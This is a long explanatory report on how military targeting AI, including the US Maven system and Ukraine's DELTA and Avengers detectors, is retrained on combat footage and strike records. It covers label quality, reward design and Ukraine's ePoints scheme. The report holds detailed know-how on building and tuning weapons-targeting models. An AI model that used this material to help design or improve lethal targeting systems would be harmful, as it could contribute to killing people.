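# What targeting systems learn when they are retrained on combat results

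## What does it mean to retrain a targeting system on combat results?

A targeting system combines the sensors, software and people that an armed force uses to find and choose things to attack. Some of the software now consists of machine-learning models that pick out vehicles in drone video, score people on how likely they are to be fighters, or steer a drone through its last seconds of flight. Developers train these models on examples instead of writing rules for them. A tuning procedure adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers match the examples. Retraining repeats the tuning with newer examples. Retraining on combat results means taking those examples from the war itself: what the sensors recorded, what operators agreed was a target, and what the weapon hit.

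Developers retrain targeting models because the enemy changes. Both sides in Ukraine put out inflatable tanks and false artillery positions, and a model that has not been trained on the latest decoys will tend to mistake them for real targets. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a think-tank study that draws on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, reports that Ukrainian engineers frequently retrain their recognition models on fresh operational data for this reason. It gives the example of Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that identifies drones and missiles by sound. When a new type of drone appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings to train the model, and then upgrades every station remotely. A retraining cycle is one such round of collecting new data, labelling it, updating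 the model and fielding it again.

Zvook's model has to learn which drone makes which noise, and that doesn't depend on whether anyone shot the drone down. Training gets more complicated when the data includes the outcome of an attack, as following a single attack shows.

### One engagement and the records it leaves

An engagement is one use of a weapon against one chosen target. James Andreasen, a US Army helicopter pilot who spent six months with the American assistance mission for Ukraine, described how one begins for the Modern War Institute at West Point. An operator has thirty live drone feeds on a screen. Avengers, the AI detector built into Ukraine's battlefield management system DELTA, flags a probable vehicle in one of them. The operator decides what the object is and publishes it to a shared map. A nearby crew can then attack it if the local commander has delegated the authority.

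By this point the engagement has produced the video, the detector's alert and the operator's entry. The entry contains coordinates, a time, an image, the source, the operator's handle and a classification. The classification should be only as specific as the evidence allows: "howitzer" if the operator can tell, "car" or "unknown" if not. Analysts can correct it later, when another crew sees the vehicle from a better angle. A target confirmation is a human's recorded agreement that a flagged object is a valid target. It can combine two judgements, what the object is and whether anyone may attack it, and a dataset that stores only "confirmed" doesn't distinguish between them.

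The next step is the strike. With VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian guidance kit that CSIS describes, the pilot flies the drone until the target is in view, confirms it by eye and switches on the lock. The drone then holds the selected point and makes its final descent without further input. The data from this step can include the approach video, the aim point and readings of how badly the enemy was jamming the radio link. A one-way drone's video stops at impact, so another camera is needed to see what happened. The military's estimate of what the strike did is called the battle damage assessment. A record that the weapon hit, damaged or destroyed its target counts as a strike success, but a hit may not destroy the target. VGI-9 will usually get a drone to a tank, but not reliably to the part where a hit would destroy it.

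### Detectors, rankers and guidance

Detectors scan images of an area, classify the objects they find as vehicles, people or structures, and track them as they move. Avengers is a detector, and the US military's Maven Smart System also shows its users AI detections. The natural training record for a detector is an image in which someone has marked and named each object. Operators' confirmations can supply these names with little extra work, because operators already produce them all day.

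Other systems rank people or places. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) sorts military AI by task and gives two Israeli examples. Lavender combines phone and messaging patterns, social media connections and frequent changes of residence into a risk score for each person. Gospel uses drone footage, intercepts and movement data to suggest buildings, tunnels and other infrastructure as targets. Such systems could be trained on files on people whom intelligence officers have already judged to be fighters, on old target lists, or on analysts' past approvals and rejections. Strike reports are poor training data for them, because a report that a bomb destroyed an apartment does not establish who was inside or whether the score that led to the strike was right.

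Guidance models follow a target that a person has already picked. The Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law sells a module for $50 to $100 in which one algorithm tracks the target, another controls the flight, and a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline. The South Korean firm Hanwha's Cheongeom anti-tank missile uses an algorithm trained on more than 800,000 frames of target images. Wood and colleagues point out that this is under ten hours of film at cinema speed.

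Strike footage is more useful for training guidance than for training anything else, because a guidance model's only job is to reach the chosen point and the footage shows whether it did. But Andreasen warns that a stale coordinate or a weak identification can send a technically successful drone to the wrong place. That strike would still count as a complete success for guidance, because the drone reached the point it was given.

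### Labels, precision and recall

Most of these models learn by supervised training. Developers supply examples with the right answers and tune the model until it reproduces those answers and, they hope, gets new cases right too. The answer attached to a training example is called its label.

Take an invented hour of drone video in which ten tanks appear, along with a tractor and a burnt-out hull.

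| What is in the video | Detector | Operator | Strike record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 tanks | alert | confirms | hit |
| 2 tanks | alert | confirms | miss, drones jammed |
| 2 tanks | alert | confirms | no strike |
| 1 tractor | alert | confirms by mistake | hit |
| 1 burnt-out hull | alert | rejects | no strike |
| 4 tanks | no alert | never sees them | no strike |

The detector raised eight alerts, and six of them were tanks. Its precision, the share of its alerts that are correct, is 75 percent. Its recall, the share of all real targets that it finds, is six out of ten, or 60 percent. It is easy to raise one by letting the other fall. A detector that flags every dark rectangle will find all ten tanks but also raise many false alarms. Ukraine's defence ministry says that Avengers identifies 70 percent of the enemy vehicles and equipment visible in the video it processes, a figure the Modern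 War Institute repeats. That figure is the system's recall, and its precision could be almost anything.

The same hour of footage can be labeled in different ways. An analyst who reviews all of it will mark ten tanks. The operator's confirmations yield seven "targets", one of which is a tractor. Measured against those confirmations, the detector's precision rises to seven in eight, or 87.5 percent, only because the operator made the same mistake as the detector. The strike records list three hits, one of them on the tractor, and two misses, both aimed at tanks. Training a detector on these records as if "hit" meant "target" would give it the tractor as a positive example and two real tanks as negative ones.

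A "hit" label records the outcome of an attack, which depends on much more than the object that a label like "tank" describes. Ukrainian operators told CSIS that most missions by small, cheap attack drones succeed about 10 to 15 percent of the time, and that even highly skilled pilots usually manage 30 to 50 percent. The study attributes the failures to jamming, signal delay, terrain that blocks the radio link, and the difficulty of chasing a moving target. It also estimates that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from roughly 10 to 20 percent to 70 to 80 percent. A unit that fitted new guidance kits could therefore score many more hits against the same vehicles. Installing a kit can also mean replacing an analogue camera with a digital one, which changes the picture, so a detector trained on those hits might partly learn to recognise the camera. No source reports this happening,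 but a "hit" label alone would not prevent it.

A recorded hit is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real goal of a lawful and useful strike. The object's name, such as "tank", is a closer proxy but still an imperfect one, because a tank may be abandoned or its crew may be trying to surrender.

The four tanks at the bottom of the table have no confirmation and no strike record. Statisticians use the term "selective labels" for data in which the true answer is known only for cases that someone chose to act on. If the next training set contains only what operators confirmed, it will leave out those tanks. Reusing the whole frames is worse, because each unmarked tank then counts as an example of empty ground. In both cases there is a feedback loop, because the old detector's outputs affect the data used to train the new one.

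Military writers use that phrase more loosely. In *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, Ruzic (2026) describes feedback loops between the crews who fly Russia's Lancet attack drone and its manufacturer, ZALA. When crews report too little range or too weak a warhead, engineers respond within weeks by redesigning the hardware. Ruzic does not describe anyone retraining the Lancet's recognition software on strike data.

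### A hit as a reward

Reinforcement learning has a natural place for the outcome of a strike, which supervised training lacks. *AGAMOTTO* (2026), which proposes a tool for weighing tactical options, sets out the standard form. At each step, an agent observes the state of its surroundings, s, and selects an action, a, according to a policy π(a|s), a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. An action might be a small movement in some direction or firing a weapon. The agent then receives a reward, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward over time.

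In reinforcement learning, nobody has to supply the correct action. *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (2024), which trains agents for wargames, uses chess as an example. A supervised learner needs examples of the best move for each position, whereas a reinforcement learner tries different moves and learns which ones lead to reward. The difficulty is credit assignment, or working out which earlier decisions deserve a reward that arrives late.

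*An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Pursuit-Lock-Launch Missions*, also from 2024, uses a hit in this role. An uncrewed aircraft in a dogfight receives a reward that is the sum of five terms, for distance, lock, altitude, launch and success. The aircraft receives the success term only when the missile hits, not when it brings the opponent down by ramming. A reward for "opponent destroyed" would have counted ramming as well.

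In a real war, the damage assessment would replace the success term, giving a set reward for a destroyed vehicle, less for a damaged one and nothing for a miss. Retraining would shift the policy towards choices that tended to precede rewards, such as which target to put first or which angle to approach from. A tractor counted as a destroyed military vehicle would earn the full reward. Retraining on combat results is also harder in practice, because a simulator can rerun the same dogfight with different choices, while a combat trial uses up a munition, may kill someone, and happens only once.

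No fielded system is publicly known to learn from real strikes in this way. The closest published design is Lockheed Martin's planning tool *DRACOLA*. It takes in battle damage assessments, recommends which targets to attack again, and adds or removes targets on the lists for coming days. Its rewards include making progress on the campaign's measures of effectiveness and disturbing existing plans as little as possible. But it trained on scenarios that experts built and software then multiplied, and the company names no force that uses it. Helsing's Centaur, which flew a Saab Gripen E against a piloted Gripen in a test, also uses reinforcement learning, but it learned from virtual air combat.

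Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard combat system, is in service and receives new weights from mission data. According to Lockheed Martin's *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats* (2026), specialists process data downloaded from ships and produce the update in hours, while the manual process took weeks. The company's example is a radar that better separates true threats from other tracks. The label in this case, as with Zvook, describes what the object is.

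The strongest evidence that targeting systems learn from combat through reinforcement learning comes from CSIS, which says that some Ukrainian target-recognition systems use the method and that such techniques can improve accuracy from one operation to the next. But CSIS does not say what the reward is, and it describes the tools then on the battlefield as limited to basic recognition and tracking, so the passage seems to be more a prediction than a report of observed use.

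There is plenty of combat footage to retrain on. *Ukraine collects vast war data trove to train AI models* (Hunder, 2024) reported that OCHI, a non-profit system, had stored two million hours of video from Ukrainian drone crews. Its founder, Oleksandr Dmitriev, described a potential use for the footage, in which software would work out which flight paths and angles of attack give a weapon its best results. In March 2026, Ukraine opened a portal that gives allied governments and defence companies access to combat footage on the same scale, according to *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (Ritters, 2026).

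### Documented, inferred, or shown elsewhere

Armed forces keep most information about retraining secret, and some claims about it are more trustworthy than others. Some practices are documented, meaning that an official, a company, a published record or a first-hand witness describes the practice itself. Yurii Myronenko, inspector general at Ukraine's defence ministry, told UNITED24 Media that developers submit their code to a secure platform, where the training takes place. His account documents training on Ukrainian military data, but not which labels the developers use. Documented claims can still be wrong. The account of Aegis, for example, comes from the company that sells it.

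Other claims are inferred by combining documented facts. Wood and colleagues acknowledge that writing about secret systems takes "educated guesswork or deduction". If one set of sources shows that an army stores the results of its strikes, and another shows that companies train models on that army's data, it is reasonable to suspect that strike results serve as labels somewhere. This remains a suspicion until someone describes it being done. Andreasen writes that the shared system *should* record how guidance tools perform, so that battlefield results can improve the next model, and a hurried reader could easily mistake that recommendation for a report of current practice.

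Evidence that comes only from a model or from another field gives the weakest support for a claim about a particular army. The dogfight reward and the table of tanks are evidence of this kind, as are findings from hospitals or police forces that retrain software on their own past decisions. Such evidence can be rigorous. A simulation can prove that a certain reward always produces a certain behaviour, but it cannot show that anyone has connected that reward to a weapon.

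## How does the United States retrain its target detectors?

The US military has retrained target detectors on footage from live operations since December 2017, when Project Maven sent its first models to a war zone. The Pentagon had founded the project that April to find people, vehicles and buildings in drone video, because its drones filmed far more than its analysts could watch. Officials talked quite openly about retraining in the first year and have said much less since. Maven has for years been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of a book on the project by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson.

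"Maven" now refers to both the detectors and the Maven Smart System, a platform that Palantir built. The platform shows the detections on a map alongside many other feeds, and staff can use it to choose a target, pick a weapon and order the strike. Retraining changes the detectors, but people see the detections and accept or reject them on the platform.

### Six updates in about a week

Allen (2017) reported that people had labelled more than 150,000 images one by one for Maven's first training sets, and that the team wanted a million by the end of January 2018. The team trained on thousands of hours of archived drone video from the Middle East, according to a Defense One article that UAS Vision reprinted. The article quotes Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project. Two later accounts are C4ISRNET's report on a May 2018 talk by Lieutenant Colonel Garry Floyd, Maven's deputy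 chief, and Manson's book, which draws on hundreds of interviews. The four accounts differ on where the first model went and how well it worked.

| Account | Place | Updates | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAS Vision, quoting Shanahan | undisclosed site in the Middle East | six in about eight days | correct about 60% of the time after a few days, about 80% after just over a week |
| Allen | "the fight against ISIS" | no number given | strong praise from intelligence users |
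| C4ISRNET, quoting Floyd | Africa Command | six in five days | perhaps "a few silly mistakes at first" in a new region |
| Kraus, on Manson's book | Somalia | no number given | operators found it useless and disconnected it; more than half of detections wrong |

The place was probably Somalia. Floyd, who helped run the project, named Africa Command, and Manson names Somalia. One detail in the Defense One article also fits Africa better than the Middle East: the team had trained on Middle Eastern video, which differed from the region where it deployed. Shanahan's examples of such differences were more scrub, fewer buildings and unfamiliar animals. The shorter figure for the number of days may come from Shanahan, who also called the first five days of a deployment the time to refine a model.

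The performance figures are harder to reconcile, but they could all be true if they measure different things. Suppose a video contains 100 people and vehicles, and the detector boxes all of them and names 80 correctly, but also draws 80 boxes around bushes and shadows. It has correctly named 80 percent of the real objects, but only 80 of its 180 boxes are right, a precision of 44 percent. An operator would mostly notice the boxes around bushes and shadows. This is a guess, because neither account explains how anyone measured performance. Allen may also have heard praise from different users than the special operators Manson describes.

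The rise from 60 to 80 percent is therefore modest evidence that retraining helps. It makes sense that a detector improves quickly when its developers train it on images of the place where it is flying. But if the test footage came from the same few days as the new training images, a high score would be a poor guide to how well the detector works elsewhere.

Disconnecting the system also hindered retraining, because people can't correct detections they don't see. Manson reports that a Maven contractor later helped the operators get some use out of the software. During one live raid, the software detected a person hiding in the bushes whom every human screener had missed.

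### The "train AI" button

Floyd's talk describes in unusual detail how a correction got from the field into the model. Maven's engineers had put a button marked "train AI" in the analyst's display. Floyd's example was a palm tree that the detector had identified as a person.

An analyst who sees the mistake presses the button, and the software saves the video frames from just before and after that moment. The clip leaves the theatre and goes to a labelling team, who correct the labels. The developer retrains and optimises the detector with the new labels, and Maven sends the new version back to the field. The team had expected this to take a long time, but Floyd said that it took about a day or less.

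Some of the best labellers, he added, were airmen waiting for orders or a security clearance, who could spend their first three or four months of service on the work. So the analyst who knew the area reported an error, and a newcomer far away might decide the correct label. This works for identifying a palm tree, but it would work badly for labels that require local knowledge, such as telling a militia's pickup from a farmer's. Maven's early labels named people, vehicles and buildings, and did not require such judgements.

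The button captures only errors that someone notices. In the invented hour of drone video, only the burnt-out hull would lead to a correction. Nobody would press the button for the tractor, which fooled the operator too, or for the four tanks that nobody saw. One of those tanks might still get into the training data if it stood near the hull and the labellers marked everything in the saved frames.

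A detector trained only on such corrections would probably raise fewer false alarms but keep missing what it had missed before. It might miss more, since an easy way to stop mislabelling palm trees as people is to label fewer objects as people. Developers can limit this by mixing the corrections into a large set of fully labelled images, which Maven had.

Floyd also described a control that let analysts set the minimum confidence for the detections they saw. Some might want only detections at 80 percent or higher, while others might go down to 20 percent to catch things a human would normally overlook. This setting also limits which mistakes analysts can report, because an analyst working at 80 percent never sees detections below that level and cannot correct them.

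The labels in this process all name objects, and none of them depends on whether anyone attacked the object or how the attack turned out.

### Overnight retraining for Ukraine

Companies build most of Maven's detectors, so the military can retrain a detector only while a company is willing to maintain it. Google employees protested against the project in 2018, and Google let its contract end in 2019. Another firm then maintained Google's algorithms until Apple bought that firm in early 2020 and stopped the work. By the time Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Maven was relying on companies including Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business.

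In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson described what happened next. US European Command set up a targeting cell with help from the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army formation that deploys at short notice. The detectors were not very good at first, because nobody had adapted them to Ukraine, snow or tanks. Staff gathered more data and satellite footage, called the companies to demand better algorithms, and got the models retrained overnight. They trained the models on the long line of Russian tanks trying to reach Kyiv.

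The column was convenient training material because it held many military vehicles in one place and there was little doubt about whose they were. But tanks queuing on a winter road share features that a single tank hidden under trees lacks, so a detector trained mostly on the column could come to rely on the road and the queue to recognize tanks. This is a general risk with such data and has not been reported as a fault of the 2022 models.

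By May, the corps was frequently sending Ukraine what it called "points of interest", a name chosen to avoid implying that the United States was fighting Russia directly. These often included a potential target's slightly imprecise location, its elevation and a time. The corps sent 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest, according to Kraus, but these figures don't measure accuracy. Ukrainian forces carried out the strikes, and Manson's account of the retraining mentions imagery of the tank column but not the strikes' results.

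The usual cycle was slower. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and found that each round of development, testing, feedback and production took 90 days. The corps timed the cycle to fit a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which build up from simple simulations to live fire at practice targets. The program sometimes gave several companies the same task, including computer vision, to compare their approaches. The cycle covers the whole software platform, so it is consistent with Floyd's one-day turnaround for a detector.

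Exercises also have an advantage over combat as a source of labels, because the organisers know where they put the practice targets and can count the ones a detector missed.

Soldiers told Probasco's team that they had noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed. It still worked, but they reported the problem to the developers, who improved it for different conditions. At other times, operators switched off algorithms that had become less accurate. Switching off a bad detector keeps its errors out of later decisions, but it also means the detector produces no new mistakes for anyone to correct. Both responses depended on someone noticing the decline, which is harder when a detector starts missing things than when it starts marking snowdrifts as targets.

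Probasco also reports that the Smart System can store battle damage assessments, and that its workflow runs from the analysts who review images to the units that fire and back to analysts who examine the damage. Detections and strike results can therefore be stored in the same system. Joining them to make training data would be a fairly small technical step, though Probasco does not report that anyone has done so.

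### Who runs Maven, and who labels its images

Responsibility for Maven has moved several times. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the Pentagon split the project in 2022. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the military, took over the imagery work, including producing detectors. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the Smart System's licences and managed its text functions.

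In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that administration and oversight of the Smart System move from NGA to the AI office. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) reports that he also wanted the system to become a program of record, with more stable funding, by the end of September. In November, the Pentagon renamed the AI office the Super Intelligence Office, according to Newsroom America.

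Feinberg's order concerns the platform. Published accounts of it do not mention moving detector production, so NGA probably still makes the detectors. If so, one organisation runs the screens on which people judge detections, and another trains the models that produce them.

NGA spends heavily on human labels. Its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* credits Maven with millions of data labels and links to a news report of a plan to buy more than $700 million worth of labelling, probably over several years. The same news report puts annual global spending on data labelling two years earlier at about $800 million. NGA also aims to increase "analyst feedback to models" and to convert more of its analysts' structured observations into labels. These observations are standardised records of what analysts see in imagery. Both efforts would turn ordinary analytical work into training data, much as the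 "train AI" button did, but the observations would also include objects that the detector had identified correctly or had missed.

The Smart System lets users validate the labels that Maven's AI assigns, according to CSIS. Some of these validations may well become training labels, but CSIS presents them as a check on the AI, and NGA lists analyst feedback as something to increase without describing how it reaches a model. It is also unclear how useful such labels would be, since one officer told Manson about approving detections in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

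The number of possible corrections has grown. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that the platform had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September, after the United States went to war with Iran. Cameron Stanley, the head of the AI office, said Maven helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. He also said the department develops algorithms and deploys them, and the operational community then reworks the process "to improve things". From this we know that users influence the system, but not whether their confirmations or the results of those 13,000 strikes become training labels.

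The Pentagon declined to answer DefenseScoop's questions about the platform's transition, citing operational security. MeriTalk reports that NGA has accredited one of Maven's models under its own review scheme. How often the agency retrains its detectors in 2026 is not public. Floyd's figure of a one-day turnaround is eight years old, so it is not reliable evidence of the current pace.

Manson's interview includes a recent case of retraining for a different sensor. Developers took Maven detectors that had looked for objects such as tanks in satellite images and adapted them to run on board drones. They trained the detectors on a huge amount of data from the Indo-Pacific, including data on Chinese destroyers. The new versions could sometimes recognise a destroyer, and the military showed this to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the summer of 2025. Despite the large amount of data,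 the effort then proved somewhat disappointing. Fitting the software to many kinds of drone was difficult, the algorithms arrived late, and commercial firms said their own algorithms were fine without Maven.

### Do Maven's language models learn from its users?

The Smart System also contains large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. They answer analysts' questions, suggest courses of action and look for patterns across thousands of detections, but they do not find tanks in images. Anthropic's Claude did this work until 2026, when the Pentagon blacklisted the company in a dispute over its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In September, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that Maven had switched months earlier and that its users liked the newer ChatGPT and Grok models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads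 off Anthropic by October*). A month later, Toh and Mullins were less sure that the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement (2026, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*).

Using these models on classified material does not by itself retrain them, since they can answer questions about a report without any change to their weights. The Pentagon's language models worked this way in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which summarises an investigation by MIT Technology Review. Earlier contracts had allowed training on classified data only for older computer-vision models, the family that includes Maven's detectors.

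The investigation, which cites a US defence official, found that the Pentagon was discussing using accredited data centres to train a copy of a company's model on classified data. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. The Pentagon planned to first test how well models did after training on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* lists OpenAI and xAI as the likely partners. It also includes a warning from Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, that sharing one such model across the whole department could reveal secrets to personnel who were not cleared to know them.

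Six months later, the Pentagon was still short of places to do the training. Harper reports that James Mazol, a senior research official, said in September that the department could not use commercial data centres to train a model on classified data. The department was asking Congress to fund government-owned centres through a program called AI Arsenal.

The companies' contracts suggest close cooperation but do not show whether training has begun. For *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) obtained documents on the agreements that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025. All four agreements contain an "information sharing" provision for a two-way exchange of data. The data might be used for training, but it could equally be used for testing or technical support.

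If the plan goes ahead, the training material could include surveillance reports and battlefield assessments, which would introduce a new kind of label. A language model usually learns from documents by predicting the next word, and the word that appears in the document counts as the right answer. If an assessment listed a wrecked tractor as a destroyed armoured vehicle, training would reward the model for repeating the mistake.

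## How does Ukraine turn strike records into training data?

Ukraine stores the sighting of a target and the result of the strike on it in one system, DELTA, and trains detectors on images from that system. If any army uses strike results as training labels, Ukraine is a likely candidate. Its government publishes more about the process than the Pentagon does, but the published material describes training only on labelled images of objects and doesn't mention training on whether strikes succeeded.

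### From an alert to a verified hit

Drone crews stream video into Vezha, the part of DELTA that handles live footage. After an operator checks an Avengers alert, it appears as an entry on a DELTA layer, a map overlay for units with permission to see it. Other crews attach later sightings to the same entry, and an intelligence cell called 2IIC refines it, according to the Modern War Institute.

This history could produce very good labels. Suppose a drone films a blurred shape under a tree on Monday, and another crew identifies it as a howitzer on Tuesday. An annotator could then label the blurred shape a howitzer, and that image would improve a detector more than another clear picture of a howitzer in a field. It isn't public whether Ukraine's annotators do this.

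A strike adds two more records. One is a mission report, which crews have filed since early 2026 in Mission Control, DELTA's module for managing drones. The defence ministry's *Two months since the launch of Mission Control within the DELTA ecosystem* says it replaced two written reports that could take a busy unit several hours. Each crew enters the drone type, route and mission, according to the ministry's *Over 150,000 digital reports*.

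The other record is a claim for points. The unit uploads video of the strike, and specialists at Brave1, the government's defence technology agency, check it and decide how many points to award. Brave1 took over this work in mid-2025, according to United24 Media. Each claim needs at least two videos, according to The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game*, which describes a case from April 2026. Video from an attack drone cut out as the drone flew at a Russian soldier, and video from a surveillance drone showed the soldier lying motionless.

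BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* (2025) describes a visit to some of the analysts who check the videos. They sort successful strikes into "hit" and "destroyed", which earn different numbers of points. One analyst said artillery was the hardest to assess because Russian crews hide and dig in their guns so well.

### How many strikes DELTA records

The number of verified strikes has grown quickly.

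| Period | Verified results |
|---|---|
| two months to early October 2025 | more than 130,000 targets destroyed or damaged |
| January 2026 | 105,798 drone hits |
| June 2026 | 200,218 drone hits |
| October 2026 | 257,264 drone hits |

The 2025 figure comes from Denys Shmyhal, then defence minister, in Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare*. The ministry's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* gives the January and June figures, and Averre's *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (2026) gives the October figure. The figures cover people, vehicles, weapons, shelters and enemy drones shot down.

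The ministry also says DELTA collected 820,000 reports on engagement results in the year to mid-2026, including almost 240,000 on enemy personnel. That total is too low to match the monthly figures. Even if hits had stayed at January's level through May, the first half of 2026 would come to about 729,000, and the second half of 2025 would add several hundred thousand more. The 820,000 reports probably cover a narrower set of targets, though the ministry doesn't explain the difference.

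Averre notes that a recorded hit does not necessarily mean the target was destroyed. Ukrinform's *У жовтні Сили оборони ліквідували майже 24 тисячі російських загарбників* reports that Brave1 verified hits on more than 41,000 Russian soldiers in October 2026, of whom nearly 24,000 died. By this count, about four in ten soldiers survived a verified hit.

Ukraine's General Staff separately estimated total Russian losses that month at 49,040 people, according to h.ua's *Жовтень став рекордним для Сил безпілотних систем України* (2026). This estimate covers every kind of weapon, so the two figures are compatible if drones caused more than four fifths of the losses. But both come from the Ukrainian side, so neither independently confirms the other.

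### Does DELTA record the misses?

A model trained on strike results would need failures as well as successes, but for a long time DELTA mainly held successes, because units earn no points for misses. In early 2026, Deputy Defence Minister Yurii Myronenko said that officials could already see all effective missions. "But we also want to see all ineffective missions," he added (Ukrinform, *Mission Control system records more than 2,800 strikes per day*). He wanted this for budgeting, to compare what the army spends on different weapons with what they achieve.

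He seems to have got much of what he wanted. *У DELTA зафіксували понад три млн місій з ураження цілей* (Balaieva, 2026) reports, from ministry figures, that crews entered about 196,000 mission results a month at the start of the year and more than 1.8 million in September. By 1 October the module held more than three million strike missions. Ukraine verified slightly over two million drone hits between January and mid-November, about 1.6 million of them by the end of September. So well over a million strike missions appear to have ended without a verified hit, though this estimate assumes that the two counts cover the same units.

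Some missions without a verified hit will have hit something but not produced video good enough to prove it. A developer who labelled them all as failures would therefore mislabel some successes.

Ukraine's drone branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, reported flying about 151,500 strike missions in October and hitting 64,807 targets, according to h.ua. That is roughly 43 hits for every 100 missions, within the 30 to 50 percent hit rate that CSIS heard skilled pilots usually achieve.

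### What ePoints pays for

Units upload so much video partly because it earns them ePoints, which they spend on drones, jammers and ground robots in an online shop called Brave1 Market. By April 2026, 95 percent of drone units had joined, and the scheme had delivered more than 181,000 items since January, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “points-for-kills” procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front* (2026).

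The full list of values is secret, but officials have published some of them.

| Target | Published value |
|---|---|
| soldier killed or badly wounded | 2 points at first, 6 by July 2025, 12 since autumn 2025 |
| soldier captured | ten times the value of a kill |
| tank | 40 if destroyed, 20 if damaged or immobilised |
| multiple rocket launcher, destroyed | up to 50 |
| drone pilot | twice the value of an infantryman, as of May 2026 |

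Petrov's *Brave1 details evolving “ePoints” systems for decentralised procurement* lists the values of 12, 20 and 40 together, based on a briefing by Brave1's director, Andrii Hrytseniuk. In July 2025, a destroyed tank earned nearly seven times as many points as a soldier. After officials doubled the points for soldiers that autumn, it earned just over three times as many. Hrytseniuk told The Washington Post that Russia had pulled its vehicles back from the front and was relying on small groups of infantry, so the old values rewarded crews for hunting targets that were no longer there.

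Published point values differ. The BBC reported in July 2025 that a tank earned 40 points. In August, a battalion commander told The Philadelphia Inquirer that a tank earned only 8 points and a drone pilot 25 (*Drone units competition awards e-points for the most kills*, 2025). The values may have changed in between, or one of the figures may be wrong.

Officials adjust the point values to change what crews do. Mykhailo Fedorov, who created the scheme as digital minister and later became defence minister, told the BBC, "When we change the point values, we can see how motivation changes." Tumanova's *In Ukraine, the eBall system has been updated* reports that the military added incentives for reconnaissance units in 2025, and that in 2026 it added snipers, mobile air-defence teams and army aviation, along with a multiplier for new ways of using drones. A developer could also use the points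 to reward a model, but no public source reports anyone doing so.

The points probably affect the training images anyway, because they influence what crews look for and film. The effect is hard to measure. Verified hits on soldiers in October 2026 were 1.6 times those of a year earlier, which is consistent with the doubling of the points for such hits. But soldiers' share of all verified hits was only about 16 percent that month, down from 25 percent in the two months to early October 2025. Hits on other kinds of target grew faster, perhaps because Ukraine was shooting down many more drones. A change in the points is therefore a poor guide to how the mix of footage will change.

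### Disputed and rejected claims

With equipment at stake, some units exaggerate. *Destruction rating*, an article on the Ukrainian news site Censor.net, reports that in December 2024 one brigade claimed more destroyed targets than Ukraine's best-known drone units, and that other commanders in the same area doubted the verification. Robert Brovdi, who commands the Unmanned Systems Forces, has said that some units inflate their counts. In dev.ua's *There are units in which out of 100 targets submitted*, he says that checks eliminate 40 of every 100 targets that certain units submit. That figure is for the worst units, and no overall rejection rate is public.

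A soldier named Dymytro told the BBC about two other problems. Units spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits, and some deliberately attacked already disabled vehicles to earn more points. The second practice would do more harm to a training set, because a false claim about who hit a tank still comes with a correct picture of a tank. A second strike on a disabled tank produces genuine video of an explosion, and if the analysts don't recognise the vehicle, the database will record a wreck as a valuable target. A model trained on these results could learn to rank wrecks highly.

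Russian channels also circulated a false video alleging that Ukrainian soldiers upload old or AI-generated strike clips to DELTA, and that a website sells such clips. Ukrinform's *Russian propaganda spreads AI-generated fake investigation alleging “corruption”* found no active website by that name and no evidence for the claims, and a detection tool rated the narrator's voice as almost certainly synthetic. Ukrinform is Ukraine's state news agency, so it isn't neutral. Brovdi's and Dymytro's accounts of inflated claims are better evidence because they come from inside the Ukrainian military.

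### Avengers Labs and Brave1 Dataroom

Ukraine trains its detectors on Avengers Labs, a platform that the team behind DELTA built. The ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* describes a dataset of five million annotated frames, most of them from DELTA. The frames show tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and aerial targets such as Shahed attack drones. The ministry used the same dataset to train Avengers.

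Published accounts don't identify who labels the frames. The labelers may start from the classification that the operator entered in DELTA, or they may label every image from scratch. If they copy the operator's entry, they will also copy any mistakes in it.

Someone also has to choose the frames. At 24 frames a second, five million frames would last about 58 hours, while DELTA carries more than 75,000 video streams a day. Developers often take only a few frames from each clip, so the frames may well come from many more than 58 hours of footage, but they are still a tiny selection. The ministry says only that it keeps adding data with "practical value in combat conditions". Footage from verified strikes would be convenient to choose, because a unit has already cut it and an analyst has already watched it. If annotators favour it, strikes influence what the detector learns even though no label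 records a hit.

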